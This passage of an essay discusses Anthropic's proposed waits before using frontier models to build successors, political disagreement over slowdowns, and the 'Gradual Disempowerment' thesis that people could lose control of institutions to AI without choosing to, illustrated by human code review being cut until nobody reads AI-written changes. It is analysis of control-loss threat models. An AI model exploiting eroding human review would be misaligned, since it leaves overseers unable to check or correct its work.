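In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors, but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams'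 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

If each generation of models takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by at most 75 per cent. The increase could be smaller because other research can continue during the wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the six-week delay. Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's estimate that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

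The pauses show that people still had the power to stop training and would sometimes use it despite the delay. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he and OpenAI justify slowing down mainly by saying that safety work has fallen behind. This supports the capability explanation, since it implies that they would hand over more of their research once they trusted the systems to do it.

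Disagreement seems the more likely obstacle to a longer slowdown. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A strong enough rival can indeed make waiting unwise. Governments disagree too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

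Evaluators could help build trust by checking what each company does. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Losing control without choosing to

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if nobody decided to hand it over. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so institutions have a reason to serve people beyond laws and elections. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, each institution gains by using them and may fall behind if it doesn't. People then lose wages and bargaining power. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments funded by oil. The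 companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change.

This pressure may already be starting in software development. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the slowest part of the process. Suppose a code change takes 8 hours to write and 2 hours to review. If an AI writes it in 6 minutes, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.1, and review takes 95 per cent of that time. A faster AI would hardly help, but a company that halved its review time would finish almost twice as many changes as a rival that did not. If reviewers rarely find anything wrong, each cut to review time will seem sensible, until people are approving work that none of them has read.

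Critics on LessWrong and elsewhere reply that if AI systems reliably do what their users want, people can ask them for a warning and for help in keeping control. People would also still own the companies and have the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems loyal to individual users would not be enough, because each user may still gain by doing things that harm everyone collectively. A loyal adviser might tell a company to cut its reviews because its rivals have cut theirs. The critics' case is stronger if these advisers could also help rivals reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps to it. Competition may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Badly managed textile firms in India stayed in business for years, so a company that keeps people in charge might not quickly fail.

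All three explanations of restraint assume that people keep control until they choose to hand it over. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control gradually even if they prefer to keep it, have no suitable maximizer, and disagree about what one should maximize. That disagreement would make the loss more likely, because it would prevent people from agreeing on which decisions to keep.
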